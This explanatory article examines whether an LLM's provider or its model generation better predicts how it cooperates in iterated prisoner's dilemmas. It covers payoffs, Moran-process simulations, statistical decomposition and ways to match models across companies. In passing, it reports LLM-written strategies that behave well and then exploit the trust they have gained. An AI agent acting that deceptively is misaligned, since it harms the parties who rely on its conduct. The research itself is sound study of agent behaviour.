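# Does the company or the model generation better predict how LLM agents cooperate in social dilemmas?

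## What does it mean for provider or generation to predict cooperation?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. Companies now use LLMs as agents that bid, book, buy and negotiate for people, sometimes with other agents. Some of these dealings are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by defecting (looking after itself at the others' expense), but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Models differ widely in how often they cooperate. Researchers have asked whether a model's provider (the company that trained and released it) or its generation (its place in the sequence of releases) better predicts these differences.

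Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) called provider, rather than generation, the strongest correlate of where populations of LLM agents end up. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) called provider the dominant predictor of how readily a model cooperates. But Affonso also called the differences between providers "generationally unstable", because OpenAI's models had become far less cooperative over successive generations while Google's had become far more cooperative.

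### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game's history to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two suspects in separate cells who can each confess or stay silent. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both fare worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Staying silent counts as cooperation, because the suspects are cooperating with each other rather than with the police, and confessing counts as defection.

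With points in place of prison sentences, the game looks like this. The row player's points come first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation. The same reasoning applies to the other player, so two players who follow it get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

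Any payoffs in the same order make the same dilemma, so the numbers 3, 0, 5 and 1 are a convention, familiar from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Affonso and Zúñiga Bolívar both use them, as does *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), whose experiment Zúñiga Bolívar repeated with newer models. When the game repeats with these payoffs, two players who cooperate steadily get 3 points each per round, while two who take turns exploiting each other average only 2.5.

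In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds and can see what happened before, so each can punish defection or reward cooperation. One possible opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Defecting against this opponent gains 2 points in the current round (5 instead of 3) and loses at least 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). It raises the player's total score only if the player expects, on average, less than one more round, meaning the chance of the game continuing after each round is below one half. If the chance is higher than that, steady cooperation is the better plan even for a player who cares only about its own score. A milder strategy, Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It won both of Axelrod's tournaments.

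If both players know exactly when the game ends, rational players defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. That leaves nothing to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction, and people mostly ignore it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little practical difference between long games of known length and games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds. The argument matters for LLMs because Affonso tells the models how many rounds they will play. A model that defects throughout such a game might be hostile or might have followed backward induction, and its cooperation score would be the same in both cases.

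### Two kinds of LLM agent

In ordinary talk about AI, an "agent" is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work through a long task. Studies of social dilemmas often use the word for something simpler. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the game theory definition, in which an agent is anything that selects actions according to a strategy. An LLM can fill that role in two ways.

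An LLM agent can choose its moves one at a time. Affonso sends the model a short text with the rules, the history so far and a question about which option it chooses next. In a typical case, the model reads that it is in round seven of ten, that both players picked option J for four rounds, and that the other player then switched to option F and stayed there. The letters replace "cooperate" and "defect" so that those words don't influence the answer. After the model replies, Affonso adds the other player's move to the history and sends the next prompt.

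Alternatively, the model writes a whole strategy before the match begins. In their 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues asked a model to describe a strategy in plain English, then had a model translate the description into a short Python program. The program plays the match, and the model that devised the strategy makes no further decisions. The researchers chose this method partly because earlier work had found that LLMs choosing move by move could miss very simple patterns, such as an opponent that mirrors them. People can also inspect a written strategy before deploying it, and one program can play a thousand rounds without another call to the model.

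Move-by-move play and written strategies test different things. Move-by-move play records what a model does when it faces a particular history, including any failure to read that history correctly. A written strategy records what the model presents as a good plan. In their experiments, Willis and colleagues ask for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, so a model that writes a ruthless program when asked for an aggressive one is following instructions. The experiments can show how the model interprets "aggressive" and whether its aggressive programs earn more than its cooperative ones.

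### Provider, generation, lineage and tier

A model's provider is usually easy to identify, but its generation and tier need more care. Tier is a model's size and price class within its generation. For example, OpenAI released the full-size GPT-5.4 in early March 2026 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, about two weeks later. All three belong to the same generation but differ in tier. Willison's *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano* (2026) lists the price of a million input tokens (word fragments) as $2.50 for GPT-5.4, $0.75 for mini and $0.20 for nano.

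A lineage is a series of models from one provider, each meant to replace the one before. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mini belong to the same lineage. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*, which compares the two models, each at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Generation (by version) | Tier | Coding test (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | Computer-use test (OSWorld-Verified) |
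|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 | full size | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.4 | mini | 60.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 5.4 | nano | 46.3% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | mini | 38.2% | 42.0% |

A model's product tier, such as mini or nano, can hide the effect of its generation or be mistaken for it. GPT-5.4 nano scores lower than the older GPT-5 mini on the computer-use test, but it is also the smaller product. Between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, the score rises from 42.0% to 72.1%.

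This mistake is much easier to make with cooperation, because nobody has a firm expectation of which way the results should go. Zúñiga Bolívar lists GPT-5.4 Mini as the successor to GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was the full-size model of its day and had its own mini version, which Affonso tested. GPT-5.4 Mini is therefore both newer than GPT-4o and in a smaller tier. If the two models behave differently, either change could be the cause, and running more games between them would not show which.

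"Generation" is ambiguous in another way, because version numbers give a usable order only within one company. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were all on sale in March 2026, so Gemini's lower number doesn't mean Google was two generations behind. Comparing models from different companies requires release dates, which can be misreported. Zúñiga Bolívar, for example, gives 2025 as the release year of GPT-5.4 Mini, which OpenAI released on 17 March 2026.

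In simulations of evolution, "generation" has yet another meaning. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) follows agents over ten generations, which are ten rounds of selection among agents that all run on the same model.

### Cooperation rate and equilibrium

Zúñiga Bolívar and Affonso make similar-sounding claims about different outcomes. Affonso's claim is about the cooperation rate, the share of a model's moves that are cooperative. Zúñiga Bolívar's is about equilibrium behaviour, the state a population of agents settles into once more successful strategies have displaced less successful ones.

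The population matters because people replace agents that do badly. Vallinder and Hughes describe two ways this can happen. Users may switch when they see that their agent earns less than other people's, or providers may change the prompt or underlying model of agents that underperform. Either way, strategies that earn more become more common. An equilibrium depends on what each strategy earns against the others, which a cooperation rate doesn't measure.

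An invented example shows the gap. Two models, X and Y, each write one aggressive and one cooperative strategy. Both aggressive strategies always defect. X's cooperative strategy always cooperates, while Y's is Tit for Tat. Each model has its own population of six agents using its cooperative strategy and six using its aggressive one. Within each population, every agent plays every other for ten rounds at the payoffs above.

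| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | always cooperate | Tit for Tat |
| Cooperative share of all moves | 50% | 25% |
| Points per cooperative agent | 150 | 204 |
| Points per aggressive agent | 350 | 134 |

X's cooperation rate is twice Y's, but under selection X's population drifts towards universal defection. Each of X's cooperators earns 30 points with each of the five other cooperators and nothing against the six aggressors, who earn 50 points against every cooperator. The aggressors therefore score higher, and they continue to do so as their numbers grow. Y's population tends towards cooperation. Tit for Tat also earns 30 points with its own kind, but an aggressor exploits it only in the first round, so over ten rounds it gets 9 points to the aggressor's 14. Even when there are only two Tit for Tat agents among ten aggressors, they score 120 points each, compared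 with 118 for each aggressor.

Game theorists have known about this pattern for decades. Defectors do well against unconditional cooperators, so they can easily invade a population with many of them. A study of LLMs' cooperation rates therefore can't confirm or refute a finding about equilibria without some account of how the models respond to defection.

Which outcome matters depends on who is asking. A firm about to send an agent into a negotiation wants to know how that agent will behave, so the natural measure is its cooperation rate, ideally against several kinds of opponent. The operator of a service that thousands of agents share needs to know which habits will spread once users notice whose assistant gets faster answers. Willis and colleagues give the example of a data service with a limit on total traffic. Each assistant can hold back or send as many requests as possible for its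 own user, and if too many do the latter, the service slows down for everybody. The assistants are anonymous and have no way to agree on rules.

### What would follow from each answer

A label such as provider or generation predicts cooperation if knowing it improves a guess about how much an untested model will cooperate. This is a weaker claim than saying that the label causes the behaviour. Suppose companies A and B have each released an old model and a new one, of the same tier. The cooperation rates below are invented, and "generation" here is based on release date.

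| | A, old | A, new | B, old | B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only provider predicts | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Only generation predicts | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Neither predicts alone | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

If only the provider predicts cooperation, a buyer who tested company A's model last year has learned something about this year's replacement, and someone who dislikes the result can switch to company B.

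If only generation predicts cooperation, switching providers has no effect on it, since rival models of the same date behave similarly. Researchers could then test one current model to learn about its competitors, but last year's tests would be out of date for all of them. In a result that at least resembles this pattern, the benchmark *CoopEval* (2026) found that all the modern models it tested, large and small, defected throughout in unmodified social dilemmas.

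In the last row, both companies average 40%, and so do both generations, so knowing only the company or only the generation doesn't help predict cooperation. The companies clearly differ at each date, and each changes over time, but in opposite directions. Statisticians call this an interaction. A buyer in this situation would have to test every release, because good results with a company's last model wouldn't help predict how its next one behaves.

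Affonso gives the example of a firm that runs its purchasing through GPT-4o Mini, is happy with how the agent treats suppliers, and upgrades to GPT-5 Mini expecting the same behavior. If the new agent treated those suppliers differently, the usual coding and reasoning benchmarks would not reveal the change, and the suppliers would probably notice it before the firm did.

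## How is the equilibrium behaviour of LLM agents measured?

Zúñiga Bolívar reached the conclusion about providers in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), using a procedure that Willis and colleagues published in January 2025. A model writes strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategies play each other, and the attitudes behind the higher-scoring strategies then spread through simulated selection. Willis and colleagues tested two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

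### Writing the strategies

Willis and colleagues have each model write 75 plain-English strategies per prompt style, 25 for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). They use three prompt styles because a model's answer can change with the wording of the question.

The Default prompt explains the game in the language of game theory and asks for a strategy with the chosen attitude. In Refine, the model lists criticisms of its Default strategy and then rewrites the strategy to address them. Prose disguises the game as one of four stories with the same incentives, such as a diplomatic negotiation over trade protocols. The model works out a high-level plan for the story, and only then receives the rules of the game and converts the plan into a strategy.

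Willis and colleagues found that all three styles produced recognisably game-theoretic strategies, so the stories seem to have done little to disguise the dilemma. In the first version of one story, academic researchers could share findings with a colleague or hide them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy. The team moved the story to commercial engineering, which solved the problem. A refusal is arguably evidence about how a model would behave, but the procedure cannot include refusals because it needs 25 aggressive strategies from every model.

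ChatGPT-4o then translates all the English strategies into Python functions, including Claude's. The researchers use the same translator throughout because they aren't testing coding ability. They check each function for safety before running it. If a function has a bug, they fix it by hand when the intended strategy is clear, and otherwise delete the strategy and ask for a new one.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics*, Zúñiga Bolívar had each model code its own strategies. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) returned to a single translator, arguing that self-coding confuses a model's choice of strategy with its skill at writing Python. (*Not a Monolith* says the original benchmark also used self-coding, but Willis and colleagues state that ChatGPT-4o translated everything.) The choice of translator can affect the results. When GPT-5.4 Mini translated for four Chinese models, cooperation was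 the most common winner in 6 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In a check with a different translator, the count rose to 9 of 12, mostly because several of the contests between cooperative and neutral strategies were close to ties. The pattern of aggressive outcomes changed less.

### Playing the matches

A match lasts 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. In some matches, each player's chosen move has a 10% chance of switching to the opposite move. This noise represents mistakes in carrying out a decision.

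To see how the attitudes fare against each other, Willis and colleagues ran 20 tournaments in which all 75 strategies in a library played each other. The table shows the average points per round for ChatGPT-4o with the Default prompt and no noise. Each column gives the points that one attitude earned against the opponents named on the left.

| Opponent | Aggressive earns | Cooperative earns | Neutral earns |
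|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| **Cooperative** | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| **Neutral** | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Two players who always cooperate each score 3 points a round, and cooperative and neutral strategies nearly reach that score with each other. Aggressive strategies outscore cooperative opponents by 2.09 to 1.55 and neutral ones by 2.26 to 1.55, but they still score less than 3 because their opponents retaliate. When aggressive and neutral strategies meet, the aggressive ones cooperate in 28% of their moves and the neutral ones in only 42%.

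The cooperative and neutral columns are almost identical. Strategies of both kinds tend to open with cooperation and then follow something like Tit for Tat. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either can't tell the two attitudes apart in this game or lean towards cooperation even when asked to be neutral, perhaps because their developers trained them to respect human values. The experiment doesn't test whether training is the cause. A win for "cooperative" over "neutral" therefore means little, and the share of runs that end in aggression is the most informative result.

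The researchers also tested the strategies against 11 standard algorithms written by people, including Tit for Tat and one that moves at random. Across 200 repetitions, the cooperative and neutral strategies of both models did well and the aggressive ones did badly. The aggressive strategies' poor results are therefore not only due to playing against other strategies from the same model, although a different set of opponents might have been easier to exploit.

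### The Moran process

Willis and colleagues then simulate populations of 12 agents. Each agent has a fixed attitude, and before every match it draws one of the 25 strategies that the model wrote for that attitude. The researchers wanted to know how the typical response to an instruction performs, so they chose a design that would stop a single clever program from taking over the population. By contrast, in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) ran the same kind of simulation with individual strategies, for every pair among 164 of them.

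The simulation is called a Moran process, after Patrick Moran, who proposed it in 1958 as a model of genes spreading through a small population. It repeats three steps:

1. Every agent plays one match against each of the other 11. Its total payoff is its fitness.
2. The simulation picks one agent to copy. An agent with twice the fitness of another has twice the chance.
3. The copy replaces an agent picked at random, with no regard to fitness.

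The run stops when all 12 agents have the same attitude. Suppose there are *a* aggressive agents with fitness *A* each, *c* cooperative agents with fitness *C*, and *n* neutral agents with fitness *N*. The chance that the next copy is aggressive is then

*aA* ÷ (*aA* + *cC* + *nN*).

Willis and colleagues start with either a balanced population of four agents per attitude (4:4:4) or one of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents (8:2:2). They use the second to test whether a population can escape from an aggressive majority. They run each condition 100 times and count how often each attitude takes over. In one run they illustrate, which starts at 8:2:2, the neutral agents disappear first, and after 29 replacements only aggressive agents remain, which is an aggressive equilibrium.

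One attitude eventually takes over even when all attitudes earn the same payoff, because their numbers vary by chance and an attitude that falls to zero can't come back. If the process runs for long enough, all 12 agents will descend from just one of the original 12. With equal payoffs, each original agent has a 1 in 12 chance of being that ancestor. Aggression therefore has a 67% chance of taking over if eight of the original agents are aggressive, and a 33% chance if four are. Selection favours an attitude that takes over more often than its starting share, and works against one that does so less often.

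### A worked example

The payoff table for ChatGPT-4o gives the expected fitness of each agent. In the 8:2:2 population, an aggressive agent meets seven other aggressive agents, two cooperative ones and two neutral ones, while a cooperative agent meets eight aggressive agents, one cooperative one and two neutral ones. Adding up the points per round over the 11 matches gives:

- Aggressive: 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.37
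- Cooperative: 8 × 1.55 + 1 × 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.38

A neutral agent gets 21.37 as well. Nobody has an advantage, so aggression should win about as often as its starting share of 67%. It won 66% of the runs. (The three percentages that Willis and colleagues print for this condition add up to 102, so at least one of them must be slightly wrong.)

The tie is unstable, however, and the population soon moves away from it. With nine aggressive agents, each earns about 21.0 and the others about 19.9, so selection favours aggression. With seven, the aggressive agents earn about 21.7 and the others about 22.8, so selection works against aggression. Early chance decides which way a run goes, and payoffs then push it further that way.

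From 4:4:4 the sums look quite different:

- Aggressive: 3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 = 22.83
- Cooperative: 4 × 1.55 + 3 × 3.00 + 4 × 2.99 = 27.16

Neutral agents get 27.13. The chance that the first copy is aggressive is 29.6%, compared with 33.3% if payoffs were equal. This disadvantage is small for one replacement, but it recurs at every step and grows as aggressive agents become rarer. The last aggressive agent in a population earns about 23.9, while everyone else earns about 31.5. In the experiment, aggression took over in only 14% of the balanced runs.

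It is possible to check how much of this follows from the payoff table alone. Cooperative and neutral agents earn nearly the same, so they can count as one group. Let r₁ be the fitness of an agent in that group divided by the fitness of an aggressive agent when the population contains one aggressive agent, r₂ the same ratio when it contains two, and so on. The chance that four aggressive agents take over a population of 12 is

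(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂r₃) ÷ (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂…r₁₁).

The numerator has four terms and the denominator has 12, so if every ratio equals 1, the formula gives 4/12, as it should. With ChatGPT-4o's payoffs, it gives about 21%. Starting from eight aggressive agents puts eight terms in the numerator and gives about 61%. The published figures of 14% and 66% are both compatible with these results, but the 14% only just, because 14 wins in 100 runs could come from a true chance anywhere between about 9% and 22%.

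### What the procedure found for two models of 2024

ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are no longer current, so their results are now a baseline for newer models. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents. The top row gives the percentage expected by chance alone.

| Model | Prompt | 4:4:4 | 4:4:4, noise | 8:2:2 | 8:2:2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance alone* | | *33* | *33* | *67* | *67* |
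| ChatGPT-4o | Default | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Refine | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Prose | 13 | 23 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Default | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Refine | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prose | 14 | 17 | 41 | 61 |

Aggression won less often than chance in 23 of the 24 conditions, though sometimes only slightly. The two companies' models differed most clearly under the Default prompt, where ChatGPT-4o's populations ended in aggression far more often (66% to 36% from 8:2:2 without noise). Under Refine without noise, the two models were nearly equal, at 19% and 16% from a balanced start and 49% and 50% from an aggressive one. In this first comparison, the size of the gap between providers therefore depended on how the researchers worded the prompt.

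Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies were harsher than ChatGPT-4o's, cooperating with cooperative opponents in 15% of moves rather than 26%, but they barely outscored Claude's cooperative strategies. The cooperative strategies retaliated so consistently that matches between the two became almost constant defection, with the aggressive side scoring 1.42 points a round and the cooperative side 1.41. (Claude's strategies often compared their own running score with the opponent's, which ChatGPT-4o's did not do.) By the same calculation as before, aggression has an advantage under Claude's payoffs only once 11 of the 12 agents are aggressive, compared with nine under ChatGPT-4o's. Willis and colleagues describe Claude as less adept at writing effective aggressive strategies.

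Self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its strategies, made aggression more profitable for ChatGPT-4o, mainly because its aggressive agents cooperated more. They earned 2.57 points against cooperative opponents, up from 2.09. Willis and colleagues regard this as a danger, because a smaller penalty for aggression gives users less reason to avoid it. Claude's results fit that concern, as the share of runs ending in aggressive equilibria rose from 4% to 16% in balanced populations and from 36% to 50% in populations that started mostly aggressive (8:2:2). ChatGPT-4o's results fit it less well. Its share rose from 14% to 19% in balanced populations, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance with 100 runs, and fell from 66% to 49% in mostly aggressive ones. The paper nevertheless singles out ChatGPT-4o with self-refinement as being at significant risk of aggressive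 equilibria when most agents start out aggressive, although the model reached them more often without refinement.

The fall occurs because aggression is no longer the best reply to aggression. Against a refined aggressive strategy, a refined cooperative strategy earns 2.53 points, while another refined aggressive strategy earns 2.20. There is therefore no tipping point beyond which aggression sustains itself. The Default prompt does produce such a tipping point, which is why Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) warn in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* that aggression could become self-sustaining under that prompt.

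Noise increased the number of aggressive endings in 11 of 12 comparisons. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise makes aggression harder to tell apart from accidents. If nobody makes mistakes, a defection after a long run of cooperation must be deliberate, but if one move in ten is an accident, the other player has less reason to retaliate, and a restrained aggressor can defect more often without being punished.

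Noise also reduces cooperation directly. Two Tit for Tat players under this much noise average 2.25 points a round, because one error sets off retaliation that lasts until another error interrupts it. Two players who always try to cooperate average 2.89. Under the Default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62 with each other, so they were more forgiving than Tit for Tat. Claude's averaged 2.07, down from 2.99 without noise. Claude's Prose strategies did much better, averaging 2.51, and Willis and colleagues suspect that a realistic story helped the model allow for accidents.

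When noise lowers all payoffs towards the same level, selection has little effect. The highest share of aggressive endings from a balanced start was 37%, for Claude under Refine with noise. An aggressive agent there has an expected fitness of 22.37, compared with 22.63 for a cooperative agent and 23.32 for a neutral one. Aggressive agents earned slightly less than the others, and won about a third of the time because they started as a third of the population. Head-to-head payoffs are therefore needed to tell whether a high share of aggressive endings means that a model writes aggressive strategies that earn high payoffs, as with ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies in an aggressive majority, or only that its three attitudes perform alike.

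With 100 runs, a result near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Zúñiga Bolívar's 500 runs per condition reduce that to about 4. But more runs reduce only the random error from the simulation, because they reuse the same 25 strategies per attitude. Another 25 from the same model might earn different payoffs. To measure that uncertainty, researchers would have to generate several new strategy libraries with the model and repeat the whole procedure for each.

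### What the method leaves out

Every population in the 2025 experiment contains strategies from one model, written under one prompt style. The results therefore apply to populations where everyone uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or everyone uses ChatGPT-4o, and people differ only in the attitude they request. They don't show what happens when strategies from the two models meet. Claude's cooperative strategies limit Claude's aggressive ones to 1.42 points a round, but the published tables don't show how they would do against ChatGPT-4o's more effective aggressive strategies. Testing this would require no further calls to a model, since the programs already exist and could play each other. In their 2026 study of larger groups playing other games, Willis and colleagues did mix models from three providers in one population.

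No one revises a strategy after seeing how it performs, either. A program can react to its opponent's moves within a match, through rules such as "defect if the other player defected twice", but it can't replace a rule that is losing points. A company whose negotiating agent kept losing money would presumably rewrite its instructions. *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators* (2026) describes an experiment with that kind of feedback, in which a model uses the results of a tournament to write improved versions of its programs. Some of the resulting programs were robustly cooperative and beat standard strategies built on reciprocity. Others were deceptive, behaving well for a while and then exploiting the trust they had gained. A library of strategies written without such feedback may well miss both kinds.

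Finally, the 2025 procedure has no mutation, meaning that no new strategies or attitudes appear once a run has begun. An attitude that dies out cannot return, so every run must end with a single attitude, whether or not that attitude could survive a challenge from another. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) does allow mutation. Its 50 GPT-4o agents carry their strategies as written prompts, which change as well as spread over 100 rounds of selection, and cooperation persists throughout.

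The payoff tables show which final populations would survive if an agent changed its behaviour. If one agent in a population of 12 aggressive agents became cooperative, it would earn 17.05 with ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies, while the aggressive agents would earn 20.19 each, so selection would tend to remove it. With the same model's Refine strategies, the cooperative agent would earn 27.83 and the aggressive agents 24.57. It might still disappear by chance, but if such agents kept appearing, one would eventually take over. A lone aggressive agent in a cooperative population would be at a disadvantage, earning 28.27 to the cooperators' 32.43. The 49% of Refine runs that ended in aggression from 8:2:2 stopped there because the rules ended the simulation. With even a little mutation, most of those populations would probably have become cooperative.

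## What comparison could separate provider from generation?

Each model has a cooperation rate from move-by-move play and a share of Moran process runs that end in aggression. To compare provider with generation, a researcher has to collect such scores for many models and work out how much of the variation is associated with the company, how much with the generation, and how much with neither.

### Dividing a score into parts

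Statisticians do this by writing each model's score as a sum:

cooperation rate = average + provider + generation + provider × generation + tier + residual

The table applies the sum to an invented model that cooperates in 52% of its moves.

| Term | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 40 | The mean of all the models in the study |
| Provider | +10 | How far this company's models are from the average, taking all generations together |
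| Generation | −5 | How far this generation's models are from the average, taking all companies together |
| Provider × generation (the interaction) | +4 | How far this company's models of this generation depart from the sum of the terms above |
| Tier | +6 | The usual difference between this size class and the average |
| Residual | −3 | Whatever is left, including measurement error and the quirks of this one model |

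*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) uses the same kind of sum to compare search systems, with added terms for the dataset and the individual query because some queries are hard for every system. In social dilemmas, the corresponding terms would be for the game, the prompt style and the opponent.

The sum above assumes that tier has the same effect at every company. If small models cooperate less than large ones at one company but not at another, testing only small models can make a gap specific to that tier look like a general difference between the companies.

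### Why the interaction matters

In the earlier example of two companies moving in opposite directions (here X and Y), X's cooperation rate falls from 60% to 20% between its old and new models, while Y's rises from 20% to 60%. Every company and generation average is 40%, so the provider and generation terms are zero. The interaction accounts for all the variation, adding 20 points for X's old model and Y's new one and subtracting 20 for the other two.

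A researcher who tested only the new models would find that Y's model cooperates three times as often as X's. The company would seem to explain the whole difference, and playing more games would only make the result look firmer. A researcher who tested only the old models would find that X's model cooperates more. Both would be right about the models they tested, but neither would learn anything about the effect of generation, because each tested only one generation.

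Even if researchers test all four models, they can't separate the interaction between company and generation from the residual, because they have only one model from each company in each generation. X's fall might reflect a change in how the company trains its models, or it might be a quirk of one release. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how LLM performance varies between languages, leaves out the interaction between model, benchmark and language because it likewise has only one score for each combination and couldn't separate that interaction from noise.

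Testing a second new model from X would help. If X's mini and full-size models both became much less cooperative, a quirk of one release would be a less likely explanation. Running more games with the first new model wouldn't help, because any quirk would affect those games too.

### Which models belong to the same generation?

Researchers can match models from different companies by release date, by version step (each company's first model, second model and so on) or by capability. Affonso's cooperation rates show how much this choice can affect the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a rate of 28.5%, and each method can match it with a different OpenAI model.

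| Rule | OpenAI model | Cooperation rate | Difference from Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version step: second Mini and second Flash model in Affonso's sample | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | +10.0 points |
| Release date: newest Mini model on sale in September 2025 | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | −22.2 points |
| Equal capability: supposing a benchmark rated the two models level | GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | −13.4 points |

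OpenAI is the more cooperative company under the first rule and the less cooperative one under the other two. The first result depends on which model counts as the first version. Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash before the models in Affonso's sample, so Gemini 2.5 Flash is its third Flash model. OpenAI's third Mini model is GPT-5 Mini, and matching these two by version step would give −22.2 points as well.

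Matching models by date suits a buyer choosing between products on sale today. It also suits the idea that the whole industry changes together, for example because companies adopt similar training methods at about the same time. Matching by version step reflects what customers experience when they upgrade, but companies release models at different speeds, so two companies' third models may come out many months apart.

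Comparing equally capable models helps check whether companies' models behave differently only because some are more capable. But which models count as equally capable can depend on the benchmark. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.4 nano beats GPT-5 mini on the coding test and loses to it on the computer-use test. Matching models this way can also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If newer models defect more because they are better at backward induction, comparing only equally capable models hides that effect of generation.

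Instead of matching models on capability, a study can adjust for capability in the analysis. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, then relates that agreement to features such as company, size and accuracy. Across 349 models, sharing a company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, so without the adjustment, the effect of sharing a company might look larger than it was if a company's models were all highly accurate.

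### The share of variance between providers

One way to compare the labels is to ask how much of the variation between models lies between companies. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take each model's distance from the overall average, square it, and add up the squares. This is the total variation.
2. Replace each model's score with its company's average and repeat the calculation.
3. Divide the second result by the first.

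The company's share of the variation in scores is 100% if all of a company's models score the same and the companies differ. It is 0% if every company has the same average, as X and Y do. The same calculation with generation averages gives generation's share.

The share of variation that provider or generation explains depends on what counts as total variation. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias LLMs' judgments, finds that differences between its 12 models account for 2.6% of the variation in bias scores and differences between its 63 test items for 6.6%. Nearly all the rest is residual. These are shares of the variation in individual results, which include a lot of chance. Averaging each model's results cancels out most of that chance, so differences between models would account for a much larger share of the variation in the averages. Provider and generation are properties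 of whole models, so model averages are the better basis for comparing them.

A label can also score well by accident, especially if it has many categories and there are few models. If someone shuffled the company names among the models at random, the expected share would be

(number of companies − 1) ÷ (number of models − 1).

Randomly assigned provider labels would explain, on average, 25% of the variation in cooperation among 25 models from seven companies, as in Affonso's sample, and 67% among four models from three companies, as in Zúñiga Bolívar's. A provider label could therefore account for two-thirds of the variation between four models even if it had no predictive value.

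The formula for generations is the same, with the number of generations in place of the number of companies. In a study with seven companies and three generations, company labels would be expected to explain more variation by chance than generation labels, so researchers should compare the share each label explains with the share expected from shuffled labels. They also need old and new models from every company. If one company contributes mostly old models and another mostly new ones, some of the variation could be attributed to either label, and no formula can divide it fairly.

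### Predicting the next model

A more practical question for a buyer is whether a new model cooperates more like its own predecessor or like rival models released at about the same time. To answer it, researchers can predict each new model's cooperation rate first from its predecessor's rate and then from a rival's, and compare the errors. If there are several rivals, researchers should average the errors across all of them instead of using only the closest, because with enough rivals one will probably be close by chance.

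The overall average is a useful check on both guesses. In the example of X and Y, X's new model cooperates 20% of the time, while its predecessor and its rival each cooperate 60% of the time. Predicting the new model's rate from either one is off by 40 points, but guessing the overall average of 40% is off by only 20.

In the sum of effects, a model shares its provider term with its predecessor and its generation term with its rival. Each pair differs in all the other terms, including the interaction and residual. If all these terms vary independently, the predecessor will on average be the closer match, measured by squared error, exactly when provider terms vary more than generation terms.

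In real data, the terms may not be independent, because a company can keep the same training methods for several releases and then change them. In this invented example, each company changes its methods once.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company X** | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| **Company Y** | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

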